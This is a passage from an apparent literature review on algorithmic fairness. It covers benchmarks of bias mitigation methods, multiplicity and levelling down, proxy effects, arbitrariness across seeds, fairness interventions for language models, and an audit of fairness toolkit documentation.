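Cruz and Hardt used only tabular data, in which each person is a row of recorded features. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested methods on seven image datasets and found that many did not reliably outperform a well-tuned ordinary model. Training on altered copies of the images helped more consistently. But the paper mainly tested whether a method narrows the accuracy gap between groups without lowering any group's accuracy, so it does not establish whether thresholds are best for equalized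 odds on images.

Thresholds can also fail on new data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied Fairlearn's threshold method in eight settings, including lending, health care and education. The method reduced disparity in 9 of the 14 combinations of dataset and model type where selection rates initially differed between groups by more than 20 percentage points. It increased disparity in three of the four where they differed by less than 5.

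All five failures among the large gaps reversed when Narla either excluded very small groups or set the thresholds on data not used to train the model. Cruz and Hardt had set their thresholds on separate data from the start. Identical runs also gave different results until Narla fixed a random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, inside Fairlearn's lottery.

### Sensitivity to settings and datasets

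Random seeds and hyperparameters can determine which method wins a benchmark. FFB used one set of hyperparameters and concluded that a penalty called HSIC offered the best balance of fairness and accuracy. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues, 2025) reran the comparison with seven in-processing methods on seven tabular datasets, varying the seed, network size, learning rate and batch size (the number of cases the model processes before each update).

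On the census data, the prejudice remover and a direct penalty on the gap in selection rates did as well as HSIC under some settings and sometimes did better. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well failed to train properly, while adversarial debiasing and LAFTR, previously unremarkable, achieved good fairness scores.

Batch size probably explains some of these changes. HSIC estimates how strongly predictions depend on group by comparing pairs of people within a batch, so small batches give it fewer pairs to compare. It did less well on the COMPAS and German credit data, which are small datasets where models were trained in small batches. FFB had combined its results across mostly large datasets, which hid this weakness.

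When Ganesh and colleagues kept only the best runs of each method, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset. Selecting the best of many runs makes every method look better, but developers do something similar when they tune a model. For ABCFair, by contrast, Defrance and colleagues chose the hyperparameters that worked best without mitigation and used them for every method, but Tan and colleagues warn that fixed settings may misrepresent how well a method performs.

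The choice of dataset also matters. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) introduced FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets. They combined these with different protected attributes to create 136 scenarios, then ran seven mitigation methods and an ordinary model on each with five seeds, producing 5,440 models in total.

No method was consistently best. Many interventions had almost no effect, changing a metric by 0.01 or less. Simson and colleagues also trained models to predict from a dataset's properties how well each method would work. For the metric they call equalized odds difference, the most important property on average was how easily the other features reveal the protected attribute. Differences in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others.

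The 44 datasets are not all independent, since they include four versions of the German credit data and ten datasets from the same American census survey. The formula that Simson and colleagues give for "equalized odds difference" compares only true positive rates, a comparison that most papers call equal opportunity. Their figures therefore measure a different notion of fairness from those of Cruz and Hardt, who count both true and false positive rates.

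The results of these benchmarks conflict less than they appear to. Cruz and Hardt found that differences between methods came largely from the quality of the underlying scores, and Ganesh and colleagues found that they came largely from tuning. In both cases, a method's reported advantage may come from something other than how it reduces bias.

### Language models on the same tasks

Li and colleagues also compared their eight conventional methods with eight that use a language model. The language model methods describe each person in words and include 16 labelled examples in the prompt, chosen or altered to reduce bias. Compared with these methods running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the conventional methods had, on average, 48% smaller gaps between groups in selection rates, 60% smaller gaps in true positive rates, and 11% higher accuracy.

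Testing four stronger models, including GPT-5, did not change the overall result on the census data, though more capable models have appeared since. Training language models on the full dataset instead of showing them 16 examples removed most of their disadvantage, but produced no statistically significant improvement in fairness over the conventional methods.

Earlier studies had reported better results for language models. Li and colleagues attribute much of the difference to those studies' test sets, which had equal numbers of people in every combination of group and label. When Li and colleagues switched from such a set to a random sample of the census data, the average gap in selection rates more than doubled.

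Balancing the test set makes the base rates equal, which removes one source of unequal selection. The earlier classifier, which had equal error rates but a 21-point gap in selection rates, would show no gap on a balanced set. The balanced test therefore hides the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds that developers face with real populations.

### Limits of benchmarks

A benchmark can measure how closely a method satisfies a notion of fairness, but not whether that notion suits the decision. Cruz and Hardt say that their work adds nothing to the debate about whether error rates should be equal. Someone who wants equal selection rates because past labels reflect discrimination has no reason to prefer the method that scores best on equalized odds.

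Benchmarks also depend on data that may be a poor guide to current decisions. Nearly 60% of the datasets in FairGround are from the United States. Cruz and Hardt avoided the COMPAS data because of serious problems with how the data were collected. They also avoided the German credit data, which describe 1,000 people from the 1970s and don't let researchers accurately recover each person's sex. Both datasets are still common in other benchmarks, including the one by Ganesh and colleagues.

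Most of these tests measure only the model's output, not whether a caseworker follows the score, whether rejected people can appeal, or what happens to those who are accepted. Group averages also don't show which individuals gain or lose, so two models with the same accuracy and the same gap between groups may accept different people. Simson and colleagues warn that even a larger and more varied set of benchmarks could encourage a superficial, purely numerical view of fairness.

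## Experiments on which individuals are affected

The example of 200 applicants with five possible scores shows how much two equally accurate and equally fair models can differ in whom they accept. Because the groups are the same size, demographic parity requires accepting equal numbers from each, but doesn't specify how many. The table shows three ways of achieving parity. Each accepts the highest-scoring applicants first and breaks ties at random.

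| Rule | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 60 | 20 | 79% |
| Parity with 20 places each | 20 | 20 | 69% |
| Parity with 30 places each | 30 | 30 | 73% |
| Parity with 60 places each | 60 | 60 | 69% |

Parity at 20 and parity at 60 have the same accuracy and a gap of zero, but they affect different people. Compared with the single cut-off, 40 people in A lose places under parity at 20 and nobody in B gains one. Under parity at 60, 40 people in B gain places and nobody in A loses one. Researchers call the existence of such alternatives multiplicity.

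### The FRAME study

In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) measured multiplicity on five datasets: American and Dutch census data, COMPAS, a bank's marketing records and credit card defaults. They trained an ordinary neural network on each, then applied mitigation methods, five for demographic parity and three for equalized odds. Where possible, they tuned the methods to reach similar accuracy and fairness.

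For each method, the researchers recorded which people received a different decision than they had from the ordinary model. They defined the overlap as the number of people whose decision every method changed, divided by the number whose decision at least one method changed. The overlap was below 9% on every dataset, and below 2% for the demographic parity methods on the credit data.

The overlap on the credit data had to be small, because reject option classification changed only 0.42% of decisions while reductions changed 18.41%. At those rates, the overlap could not have exceeded about 2.3%. The result for the American census data is more informative because the limit there was about 45%. The models' performance was also only loosely matched, with accuracy on the census data of 77.0% for reductions and 83.2% for adversarial debiasing.

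Krco and colleagues organised their comparison around five questions, which they call FRAME and recommend to developers who are choosing a model.

| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Impact size | How many decisions changed? |
| Change direction | How many people gained a positive decision, and how many lost one? |
| Decision rates | What share of each group does the new model accept? |
| Affected subpopulations | What kinds of people had their decisions changed? |
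| Neglected subpopulations | Does unfairness persist in some parts of the population? |

Post-processing methods changed the fewest decisions in most cases. On the COMPAS data, for example, reject option classification changed 14% of decisions, while the reductions approach changed 31%. On the Dutch data, however, reject option classification changed 48%, more than any other method.

Some changes worked against parity. On the American census data, more than 37% of the changes under reductions and 15% of those under learned fair representations meant rejecting a woman the ordinary model had accepted or accepting a man it had rejected. Krco and colleagues caution that such changes may be side effects of keeping the model accurate.

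The ordinary model predicted high income for 27.9% of men and 8.8% of women. Learned fair representations brought both rates to between 17% and 18%. Reject option classification left the rate for women at 8.8% and cut the rate for men to 9.3%.

These differences depend on settings as well as on the method. In *Reranking individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders ran AIF360's versions of both methods on the same census data with default settings and got the opposite order. Learned fair representations accepted 0.5% of people and reject option classification accepted 39.3%. Readers therefore cannot tell from a method's name and fairness notion whether acceptance will become rarer or more common.

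Krco and colleagues looked for features that distinguished the people affected by one method from those affected by another. Among women, marital status and education distinguished those affected by learned fair representations from those affected by adversarial debiasing. But when they retrained the methods, different features distinguished the two groups, so neither method reliably affects a particular kind of person.

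They also split the census data into ten age bands. Among people younger than 26, one group's selection rate was less than half the other's under most methods, even though the ratio across all ages was above 90%.

The same method can also affect different people each time a developer trains it. The next table gives the results of ten runs of each demographic parity method on the census data.

| Method | Decisions changed, on average | Decisions changed in every run |
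|---|---|---|
| Learned fair representations | 11.7% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| Reject option classification | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Group-specific thresholds | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| Reductions | 18.9% | 0.1% |

This is a strict test of stability, because if each affected person had a 90% chance of a changed decision in any one run, only 35% of them would have a changed decision in all ten. Reductions also produces a randomised classifier, which may partly explain its low figure. Even so, the gap between the post-processing methods and the others is large.

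### Levelling down

In the census test, reject option classification levelled down, since men lost and women gained nothing. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that many current fairness measures have this effect, which can leave every group worse off. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* reports an extreme case, in which existing fairness methods made image classifiers worse for every group, especially for the groups with the best results.

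The 200 applicants show how maximising accuracy can lead to levelling down. Moving from 30 places per group to 60 would accept 30 more people from A, 21 qualified and 9 unqualified, for a net gain of 12 correct decisions. It would also accept 30 more from B, 5 qualified and 25 unqualified, for a net loss of 20. No number of places above 30 gives higher accuracy, so maximising accuracy does not require more places. At 30 places each, the original gap of 40 people has closed through 30 more rejections in A and 10 more acceptances in B.

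Some losses are unavoidable when the number of places is fixed. If there are exactly 80 places, parity gives each group 40, so 20 people from A must lose theirs. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes losses required by a limit on places from levelling down caused by a change in the overall selection rate.

The levelling down objection comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Lang explains in *Levelling down revisited* that Parfit directed it at the view that inequality is bad in itself. That view seems to imply that levelling down removes something bad even when it helps nobody.

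Supporters of parity can reply that parity matters because people have a claim to equal treatment from whoever decides about them. The case for parity then depends on why the gap exists. If bank clerks overlook late payments only when the customer is a man, ending the practice makes men worse off and women no better off, but the men have no grounds for complaint. But if a cancer scan works better for one group, making it miss more tumours in that group doesn't correct any wrong.

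Another reply, from Baumann, is to keep parity but set a minimum for each group, which rules out levelling down. In the example, if neither group may fall below its original number of places, parity requires at least 60 places for each. Accuracy is then 69% instead of 73%, and the programme needs 120 places instead of 60.

Delaney and colleagues built a similar option into OxonFair. It works because selection rates and true positive rates rise as a model accepts more people. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that "levelling up" does not specify what the minimum applies to, so developers still have to decide.

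### Acting through proxies

Some methods, including the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues, use the protected attribute during training but not when making decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, 2017) showed that these methods close the gap between groups by relying on other features that correlate with the attribute.

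One experiment simulated 2,000 job applicants. The employer had hired purely on work experience, which averaged 5 years for women and 11 for men. Women also tended to have longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. The covariance constraint made men's and women's hiring rates nearly equal by favouring long hair. Several women with at least 12 years of experience lost their offers because their hair was short, while some less experienced men with long hair gained offers.

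Lipton and colleagues then used records of about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The programme had admitted men and women at almost the same rate, so the researchers added bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections. Applying the constraint turned 43 acceptances into rejections. Five of those 43 applicants were women, all with other features more typical of men. Many of those who gained places were men with features more typical of women.

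One such feature was the applicant's field of interest. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) notes that the constraint favoured subfields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over male-dominated ones such as machine learning. A method meant to help women therefore disadvantages those who want to enter male-dominated subfields.

The problem does not depend on the artificial hair example or the artificial bias in the admissions data. Lipton and colleagues proved that, for any given pair of selection rates, the best rule that ignores group membership is no more accurate than the best group-specific thresholds. In the admissions data, the constraint could not raise women's admission rate above 77.6% of men's. Sex-specific thresholds reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and nearly 100% while losing less than 1% in accuracy.

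### Reordering within groups

Group-specific thresholds preserve the order of scores within each group, so nobody loses a place to a lower-scoring member of their own group. Many other methods change this order. Goethals and colleagues measured the changes with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of people who stay in the same order minus the share who switch. A tau of 1 means the order is unchanged, 0 means the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means the order is reversed.

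On the census data, adversarial debiasing had a tau of 0.78 among women and 0.81 among men, so about one pair in ten switched order. The disparate impact remover had taus of 0.73 and 0.76, even though by design it preserves ranks within groups on each feature. Learned fair representations had taus of 0.00 and 0.03, so its ranking was almost unrelated to the original. Within each sex, it distinguished high earners from others no better than chance.

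Equalized odds post-processing leaves the scores unchanged, so its tau is 1, but this hides the reordering that its lottery causes.

Reordering people within a group can be justified only if the bias affects some members of the group more than others. Suppose biased records make every woman's score 10% too low. Dividing the scores by 0.9 corrects them without changing the order among women, so a lower threshold for women is sufficient. If the records underrate mothers more than other women, the order among women is wrong and a good method should change it.

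Goethals and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. Favier and Calders add in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?* (2024) that the reordering is worrying because some of the methods seem to make assumptions that rule it out.

### The role of chance in training

Krco and colleagues compared every method with a single ordinary model for each split of the data. Their figures therefore do not show how many decisions would have changed if they had only retrained that model. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) compared the effects of retraining and of fairness methods by training ten ordinary models that differed only in their random seed and applying fairness methods to each.

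In a task predicting students' performance, models trained without mitigation mostly agreed. After mitigation, predictions were consistent for about half of the students, but for 20% they were comparable to a coin flip. This inconsistency was not visible in accuracy or fairness scores. On Brazilian exam data, mitigation cut the average gap in error rates from 28 points to 4, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. With two of the methods, scores became more stable across random seeds for half of the people and much less stable for the other half. Another method produced models that gave the same predictions for about 90% of people, so mitigation does not have to make predictions more arbitrary.

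Long and colleagues give an example in which a fairness constraint leaves more models to choose from. Without the constraint, one cut-off is the most accurate, but its average gap in error rates is 0.15. Limiting the gap to 0.1 rules out that cut-off and leaves two others tied for best. People who fall between those two get a different decision depending on which one the developer happens to choose.

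As a remedy, Long and colleagues propose averaging the scores of several models. On the Brazilian data, averaging 30 mitigated models reduced the variation between seeds to that of the ordinary models. The average also remained fair in their tests, although they have not proved that it always will.

### When an arbitrary choice wrongs someone

An arbitrary choice is not always unfair. If ten equally qualified people apply for five places, any choice among them is arbitrary, but five must be turned away, and choosing by lottery wrongs nobody. Krco and colleagues therefore move too quickly from arbitrariness to unfairness when they argue that settling for any group fairness metric generally leads to arbitrariness and "hence unfairness".

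A changed decision does not necessarily wrong anyone either, because FRAME counts changes from a model that was already biased. A man who had a place only because of that bias had no claim to the place. Most methods also tended to change decisions where the ordinary model was least confident, which is often where applicants' claims are hardest to tell apart.

Some people do have a legitimate complaint, even when a method scores well on accuracy and fairness. The experienced woman with short hair can point to less experienced people who were hired because their hair was long. An applicant can also object if a method ranks her below weaker candidates from her own group and nobody has reason to think the original order was biased.

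People can also object to a loss that was easy to avoid. If the number of places is flexible, parity at 20 places per group is hard to defend, because parity at 30 is more accurate and accepts more people from both groups.

Arbitrary errors matter more when many institutions use the same model, because the same people can be excluded repeatedly. Long and colleagues cite Creel and Hellman on this point. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject one in five qualified applicants. All ten will reject about one qualified applicant in ten million if their errors are independent, but one in five if they use the same model. Averaging makes the result depend less on a random seed, but lenders who share the averaged model will still reject the same people.

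## Experiments on language models

A language model can summarise a résumé, answer a legal question or recommend whom to interview without specific training for the task. To make its answers fairer, developers train it on texts with the group terms swapped, edit its internal representations to remove information about the group, or instruct it not to discriminate. All three methods push the model towards giving the same answer whatever the person's group. This notion of fairness, identical treatment, resembles the counterfactual fairness of Kusner and colleagues but is simpler, because the texts being compared differ only in the words that reveal the group. The rest stays the same, including a school or career that group membership may have influenced.

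### Training on swapped text

*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu et al., 2018) introduced counterfactual data augmentation. For each training example, the method adds a copy that swaps gendered words, such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress", but keeps the original label.

Suppose a set of hiring records contains 100 identical descriptions of a man, 60 of them labelled "hire". It also contains 50 descriptions of a woman that differ only in the pronouns, 15 of them labelled "hire". A model trained on these records learns hiring rates of 60% and 30%. Swapping adds 50 male copies with 15 hires and 100 female copies with 60 hires. Each version now appears 150 times with 75 hires, so the prediction that minimises the loss is 50% for both. In general, if n descriptions of men have a hiring rate p and m matching descriptions of women have a rate q, both versions end up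 with

(np + mq) / (n + m)

The shared answer is therefore closer to the original treatment of whichever group appears more often.

This differs from demographic parity. In the earlier example with five possible scores, the scores are calibrated in both groups, so pooling the groups does not change any prediction, and a cut-off of 0.7 still accepts 60 people from A and 20 from B.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on models that work out which words in a sentence refer to the same person. In one model, it cut the bias linked to occupations by 66% without reducing accuracy. They measured bias by comparing the model's scores on pairs of sentences that differed only in the pronoun, so their metric relied on the same notion of fairness as their method.

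Swapping gendered words can also erase real differences. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024), a survey, gives the example of a sentence about a woman with hot flashes from menopause, which becomes one about a man with the same condition. Someone has to write each exception to the swapping rule. Lu and colleagues wrote one for gendered words that refer to a named person, so that Queen Elizabeth does not become a king.

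### Removing a direction

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers called internal representations. To find how it represents sex, researchers can average the representations of texts about men, do the same for texts about women, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, and researchers can edit the representations so that they all have the same position along it.

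This edit makes the two groups' average representations equal. Every linear model then gives both groups the same average score, as with Fairlearn's correlation remover, although decisions made by applying a threshold to those scores can still differ. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved the converse in *LEACE*, so equal average representations are equivalent to demographic parity for the average scores of all linear predictors.

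The edit also pushes the model towards treating individuals identically. If changing a name from male to female moves the representation only along the removed direction, the edit makes the two versions identical, and the model must answer both the same way. If the name also affects other parts of the representation, some difference can remain.

The information in the direction depends on the texts used to find it. If the texts differ only in the group they mention, the direction should mostly represent the group. In real biographies, men and women tend to have different jobs, so a direction found from them also contains information about occupation, and removing the direction removes some of that information.

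Belrose and colleagues removed gender from the representations of real biographies in BERT, an early language model, and used the edited representations to predict each person's profession. Their theorem concerns demographic parity, but they judged fairness by the gap in true positive rates between men and women across professions. Removing gender reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they retrained the profession classifier on the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. The theorem covers both classifiers but doesn't limit the gap in true positive rates.

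An alternative is to equalise the groups' averages separately among people with the same true label, which corresponds to equalized odds. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that this conflicts with equalising the groups' overall averages when base rates differ, much as equalized odds conflicts with demographic parity. In that case, both can succeed only if the average score is the same for qualified and unqualified people.

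He and colleagues studied privacy in image models, not fairness in language models, but the proof applies to any representation. On chest X-rays, they removed information about whether a patient had a chest tube, which is closely associated with a collapsed lung. The usual removal made collapsed lungs harder to detect, and the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Removing the information within each diagnosis instead restored most of the lost ability to detect collapsed lungs.

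### When groups should be treated differently

Treating groups identically gives wrong answers where facts or law distinguish between them. For example, American employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice, so a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, call the ability to recognise such cases difference awareness. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 assumed identical treatment.

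Their own suite has eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. Four are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts, such as which religious group could more reasonably claim asylum from a given country. The other four are normative, with answers that depend on values, such as whether to make a greater effort to recruit Black Americans into an occupation where they are underrepresented. In each benchmark, half the questions call for distinguishing between two groups and half call for treating them the same.

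Wang and colleagues use two metrics. DiffAware is the share of questions in the first half that the model answers correctly. CtxtAware is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of questions in the second half where the model wrongly picks a group. Suppose a model correctly distinguishes the groups in 600 of the first 1,000 questions and wrongly distinguishes them in 400 of the other 1,000. DiffAware is then 60%, and CtxtAware is 600/(600 + 400), also 60%. A model that always treats groups alike has a DiffAware of zero.

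Experiments in late 2024 covered ten models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 95% on two established fairness benchmarks but rarely exceeded 75% on either of two new metrics, DiffAware and CtxtAware. More capable models scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

The researchers then gave three of the larger models four prompts that earlier work had proposed for reducing bias. DiffAware fell in nearly every case. The effect was largest on the normative questions, but some correct factual answers changed too. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was. The exception was asylum. Wang and colleagues suspect that the prompts made models more willing to grant one group's claim instead of denying both.

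The factual errors are the stronger evidence against these prompts. Someone who opposes affirmative action would consider "no additional effort" the right answer to the recruitment question and a lower DiffAware score there an improvement. Wang and colleagues accept that users may hold different values and advise against averaging the benchmarks.

### Newer models and a two-step prompt

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the normative tests on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1. After each model answered a question, they told it to make sure its answer was unbiased and did not rely on stereotypes, then asked again. For the three models named here, DiffAware fell in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Both exceptions involved GLM-5.1, whose score for judging which of two offensive statements was more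 harmful rose from 13.1% to 50.5%.

The researchers also tried prompting in two steps, first asking the model whether group membership is relevant and then asking it for a decision. The table shows GPT-5.6 Luna's results on affirmative action. The benchmark has equal numbers of both kinds of question, so the last column follows from the overall accuracy they report.

| Prompt | Correct where groups should be treated differently | Correct where they should be treated the same |
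|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 76.8% | 44% |
| Instruction to be unbiased | 4.8% | 100% |
| Two-step prompt | 89.7% | 14% |

The instruction to be unbiased made the model favour neither group almost every time. Part of the change may come from asking the question twice, but the result is what one would expect if the model took "unbiased" to mean identical treatment. The two-step prompt had the opposite effect. In the first step, the model classified 96.7% of the questions as calling for different treatment, when the correct share was half.

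Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. Their two-step prompt gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, which supports the first part of this claim. But a model that distinguishes between groups nearly every time would also do well on it, so the score alone does not show good judgement.

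Training may work better than prompting. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to recognise relevant differences, raising its accuracy from 39.0% to 68.8%. They found that more accurate answers could come with more harmful explanations, so they added another round of training to repair the explanations.

### Hiring decisions

Identical treatment has more appeal in hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models résumés that differed only in signals of race or sex, such as the name, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Each prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

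With simple prompts, interview rates barely differed between groups. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared when the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11.

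The gaps were hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they were given the description of Meta's culture and answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed the gaps, but adding the top-10% rule brought them back. Deleting phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés where changing the group signal reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision.

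Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' internal representations. They found directions for race and gender using a separate set of artificial texts, and adjusted each representation v by

v′ = v − (v·u − c)u

Here u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and c is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. If those averages are 2 and 6, the edit moves every representation to position 4. Setting the position to zero instead had badly damaged some models.

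The edit requires access to a model's internals, and the researchers applied it to four open models. Gaps typically fell to below 1 point and always to below 2.5. The edit also reduced gaps when the résumés signalled race only through a college affiliation, such as Howard University or Georgetown. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. But MMLU does not measure difference awareness, so an edited model might do worse on questions where race or sex is relevant.

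Success meant equal interview rates for matched résumés. Because both groups have the same qualifications in such a test, identical treatment also produces demographic parity. This is not true of a real applicant pool in which qualifications differ between groups. Equal rates do not guarantee identical treatment of individuals. If a model accepts ten résumés only when they have a Black-sounding name and ten others only when they have a white-sounding name, the rates are equal even though changing the name would change the decision on all 20 résumés.

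Models may treat matched résumés differently for reasons that have little to do with group membership. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* that models used to search for suitable applicants could react as strongly to changes unrelated to demographics as to changes in group signals. A test therefore needs to measure the effect of unrelated edits as well, to show how much of a gap is due to the group.

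### Prompts, sampling and refusals

Whether a model is judged fair can also depend on what the evaluator asks it to write. *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026) tests a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on texts it wrote about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. The paper measures how often the texts contain words associated with stereotypes and reports the rate for the worst-affected group.

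| Type of text | Rate for the worst-affected group |
|---|---|
| Description of a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Continuation of a story | 23% |
| Notes on a workplace incident | 13% |
| Human resources memo | 4% |

An evaluator who flags any stereotyping rate above 5% would flag the model based on its stories but not its memos. Repeating the same prompts with different random seeds gave rates between 9.4% and 12.5%, and making the model's word choices more random raised the rate slightly. The result also depends on the metric, because a model that stereotypes all groups at the same high rate has no gap between groups but still has a high rate for the worst-affected group.

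Discarding refusals can change the result of a fairness evaluation. Suppose a model answers all 100 requests about group A but only 60 of 100 about group B, and 10% of its answers about each group contain stereotypes. The groups appear equal if evaluators look only at the answers, but users get 90 answers without stereotypes about A and 54 about B. Qwen rarely refused in the test, but Vladimirova and colleagues cite work by Khorramrouz and Levy that found refusal rates differing by gender, nationality and religion. Vladimirova and colleagues propose that developers publish a "Fairness Card" recording evaluation choices such as how refusals are counted.

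### Identical treatment as a default

Identical treatment is a reasonable default because anyone can test it by changing a name, and developers do not have to decide which group differences are relevant. It also guards against a model's poor judgement. With the two-step prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna wrongly favoured a group in 86% of the cases that called for equal treatment. When a model screens résumés, a candidate's race is rarely relevant, so ignoring it loses little useful information.

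Wang and colleagues object that identical treatment is popular partly because it lets researchers ignore social context, including past discrimination. They cite medical research in which models that took race into account corrected racial disparities better than models that did not. Identical treatment also leaves in place any disadvantage that already shows in a person's record.

The default is therefore easier to defend for a single task than for a general-purpose model. The same model may screen job applicants and answer questions about employment law, and an instruction or edit that helps with the first task can cause errors in the second. Wang and colleagues doubt that any single prompt can specify when a model should distinguish between groups. The prompts they wrote to encourage such distinctions raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

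Some of these findings are more likely than others to apply to current models. The arguments about swapped text and equal averages are mathematical, so they do not depend on a model's age. Prompts against bias also reduced difference awareness in most of the 2026 models tested, but not in GLM-5.1, and more capable models have been released since. The hiring gaps are less certain to persist in size or direction, because Karvonen and Marks tested models from 2025 and earlier, and the gaps changed with details as small as the format of the answer.

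## Inspections of toolkit documentation and code

Developers who want to know which fairness notion a method is meant to satisfy will usually look in a fairness toolkit's documentation. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance and colleagues examined 20 implementations of mitigation methods: 13 in AIF360, four in Fairlearn, and one each in error-parity, FAIRRET and OxonFair. For each one, they looked for eight characteristics in the API reference (a list of functions and their settings), the user guide and the notebooks (worked examples with code).

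The table counts their results. "Needs expertise" means that only a reader with advanced knowledge of AI fairness could deduce the answer.

| Characteristic | Stated | Needs expertise | Not found | Not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall approach | 14 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Compatible models | 4 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Stage of intervention | 17 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Compatible datasets | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Kinds of groups handled | 5 | 2 | 13 | 0 |
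| Fairness guarantee | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Fairness notion | 15 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Implementation constraints | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Defrance and colleagues looked for 142 pieces of information, not counting 18 entries that were not relevant. They found 79 stated plainly, could deduce another 32 with expertise, and could not find the other 31.

Of the 20 implementations, 15 state the fairness notion plainly. "Rarely documented" better describes the groups and the guarantee, each of which only five state plainly. The figure of 13 for groups needs some care because Defrance and colleagues assumed that every method can compare two groups, and recorded "not found" when the documentation gave only two-group examples without stating whether the method could handle more. A developer with four racial groups would have to experiment or read the code to find out.

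Documentation can also mislead users by omitting what a method guarantees. AIF360 includes optimized preprocessing, which edits features and labels in the training data. According to Defrance and colleagues, this method guarantees near-equal rates of positive labels in the edited data but not in the model's decisions. They found no statement about a guarantee in AIF360's documentation. They also note that in AIF360's versions of reductions, the gap between two groups can be up to twice the limit the user sets, because the limit applies to each group's distance from the overall rate. A limit of five percentage points therefore allows a gap of up to ten.

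AIF360 accounts for 28 of the 31 missing answers. Defrance and colleagues could not find about 31% of the relevant information for AIF360's methods, compared with 6% for the other four toolkits combined. Yet *AI Fairness 360* (2018), the paper that introduced the toolkit, reports that its developers "invested significantly in documentation, demos, and other artifacts". Both can be true, because a toolkit can have many pages of documentation that omit a particular fact.

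Defrance and colleagues had a reason to look for gaps, because they were proposing a new documentation format. But they were also hard on FAIRRET, which three of them developed, and found only one of its eight characteristics stated plainly. A greater weakness is that the paper does not report how many people searched the documentation or how often they agreed, even though deciding what counts as "advanced knowledge" requires judgement.

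The eight characteristics also leave out several choices that affect the result. An implementation can get full marks without documenting whether parity applies to scores or decisions, or whether the method measures a gap as a difference or a ratio.

### Methods with no setting for the notion

The three implementations without a documented notion are AIF360's versions of reweighing, the disparate impact remover and the prejudice remover. All three aim at some form of demographic parity, and none lets the user choose another notion. This may explain the omission, since an API reference has to list the available notions only when the user can choose between them.

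The audit gives this explanation some support. Twelve of the 20 implementations let the user choose a notion, and a reader can identify the available notions for all 12. The other eight each have a fixed notion, which a reader cannot identify for three of them. If the three gaps were distributed at random among the 20 implementations, all three would be among these eight only about 5% of the time.

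But all three gaps are also in AIF360, which documents less in general. If three gaps were placed at random among AIF360's 13 implementations, all three would fall among the seven with a fixed notion of fairness about 12% of the time. Coincidence therefore can't be ruled out, especially since the explanation was proposed after the data had been seen.

Some fairness notions are documented even though developers cannot change them. Fairlearn's correlation remover lets developers set only how much correlation to remove, but Defrance and colleagues found its notion in the user guide. They also found one for AIF360's learned fair representations. If the explanation is right, though, developers are least likely to learn about the notions they cannot change.

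### Two implementations of the same paper

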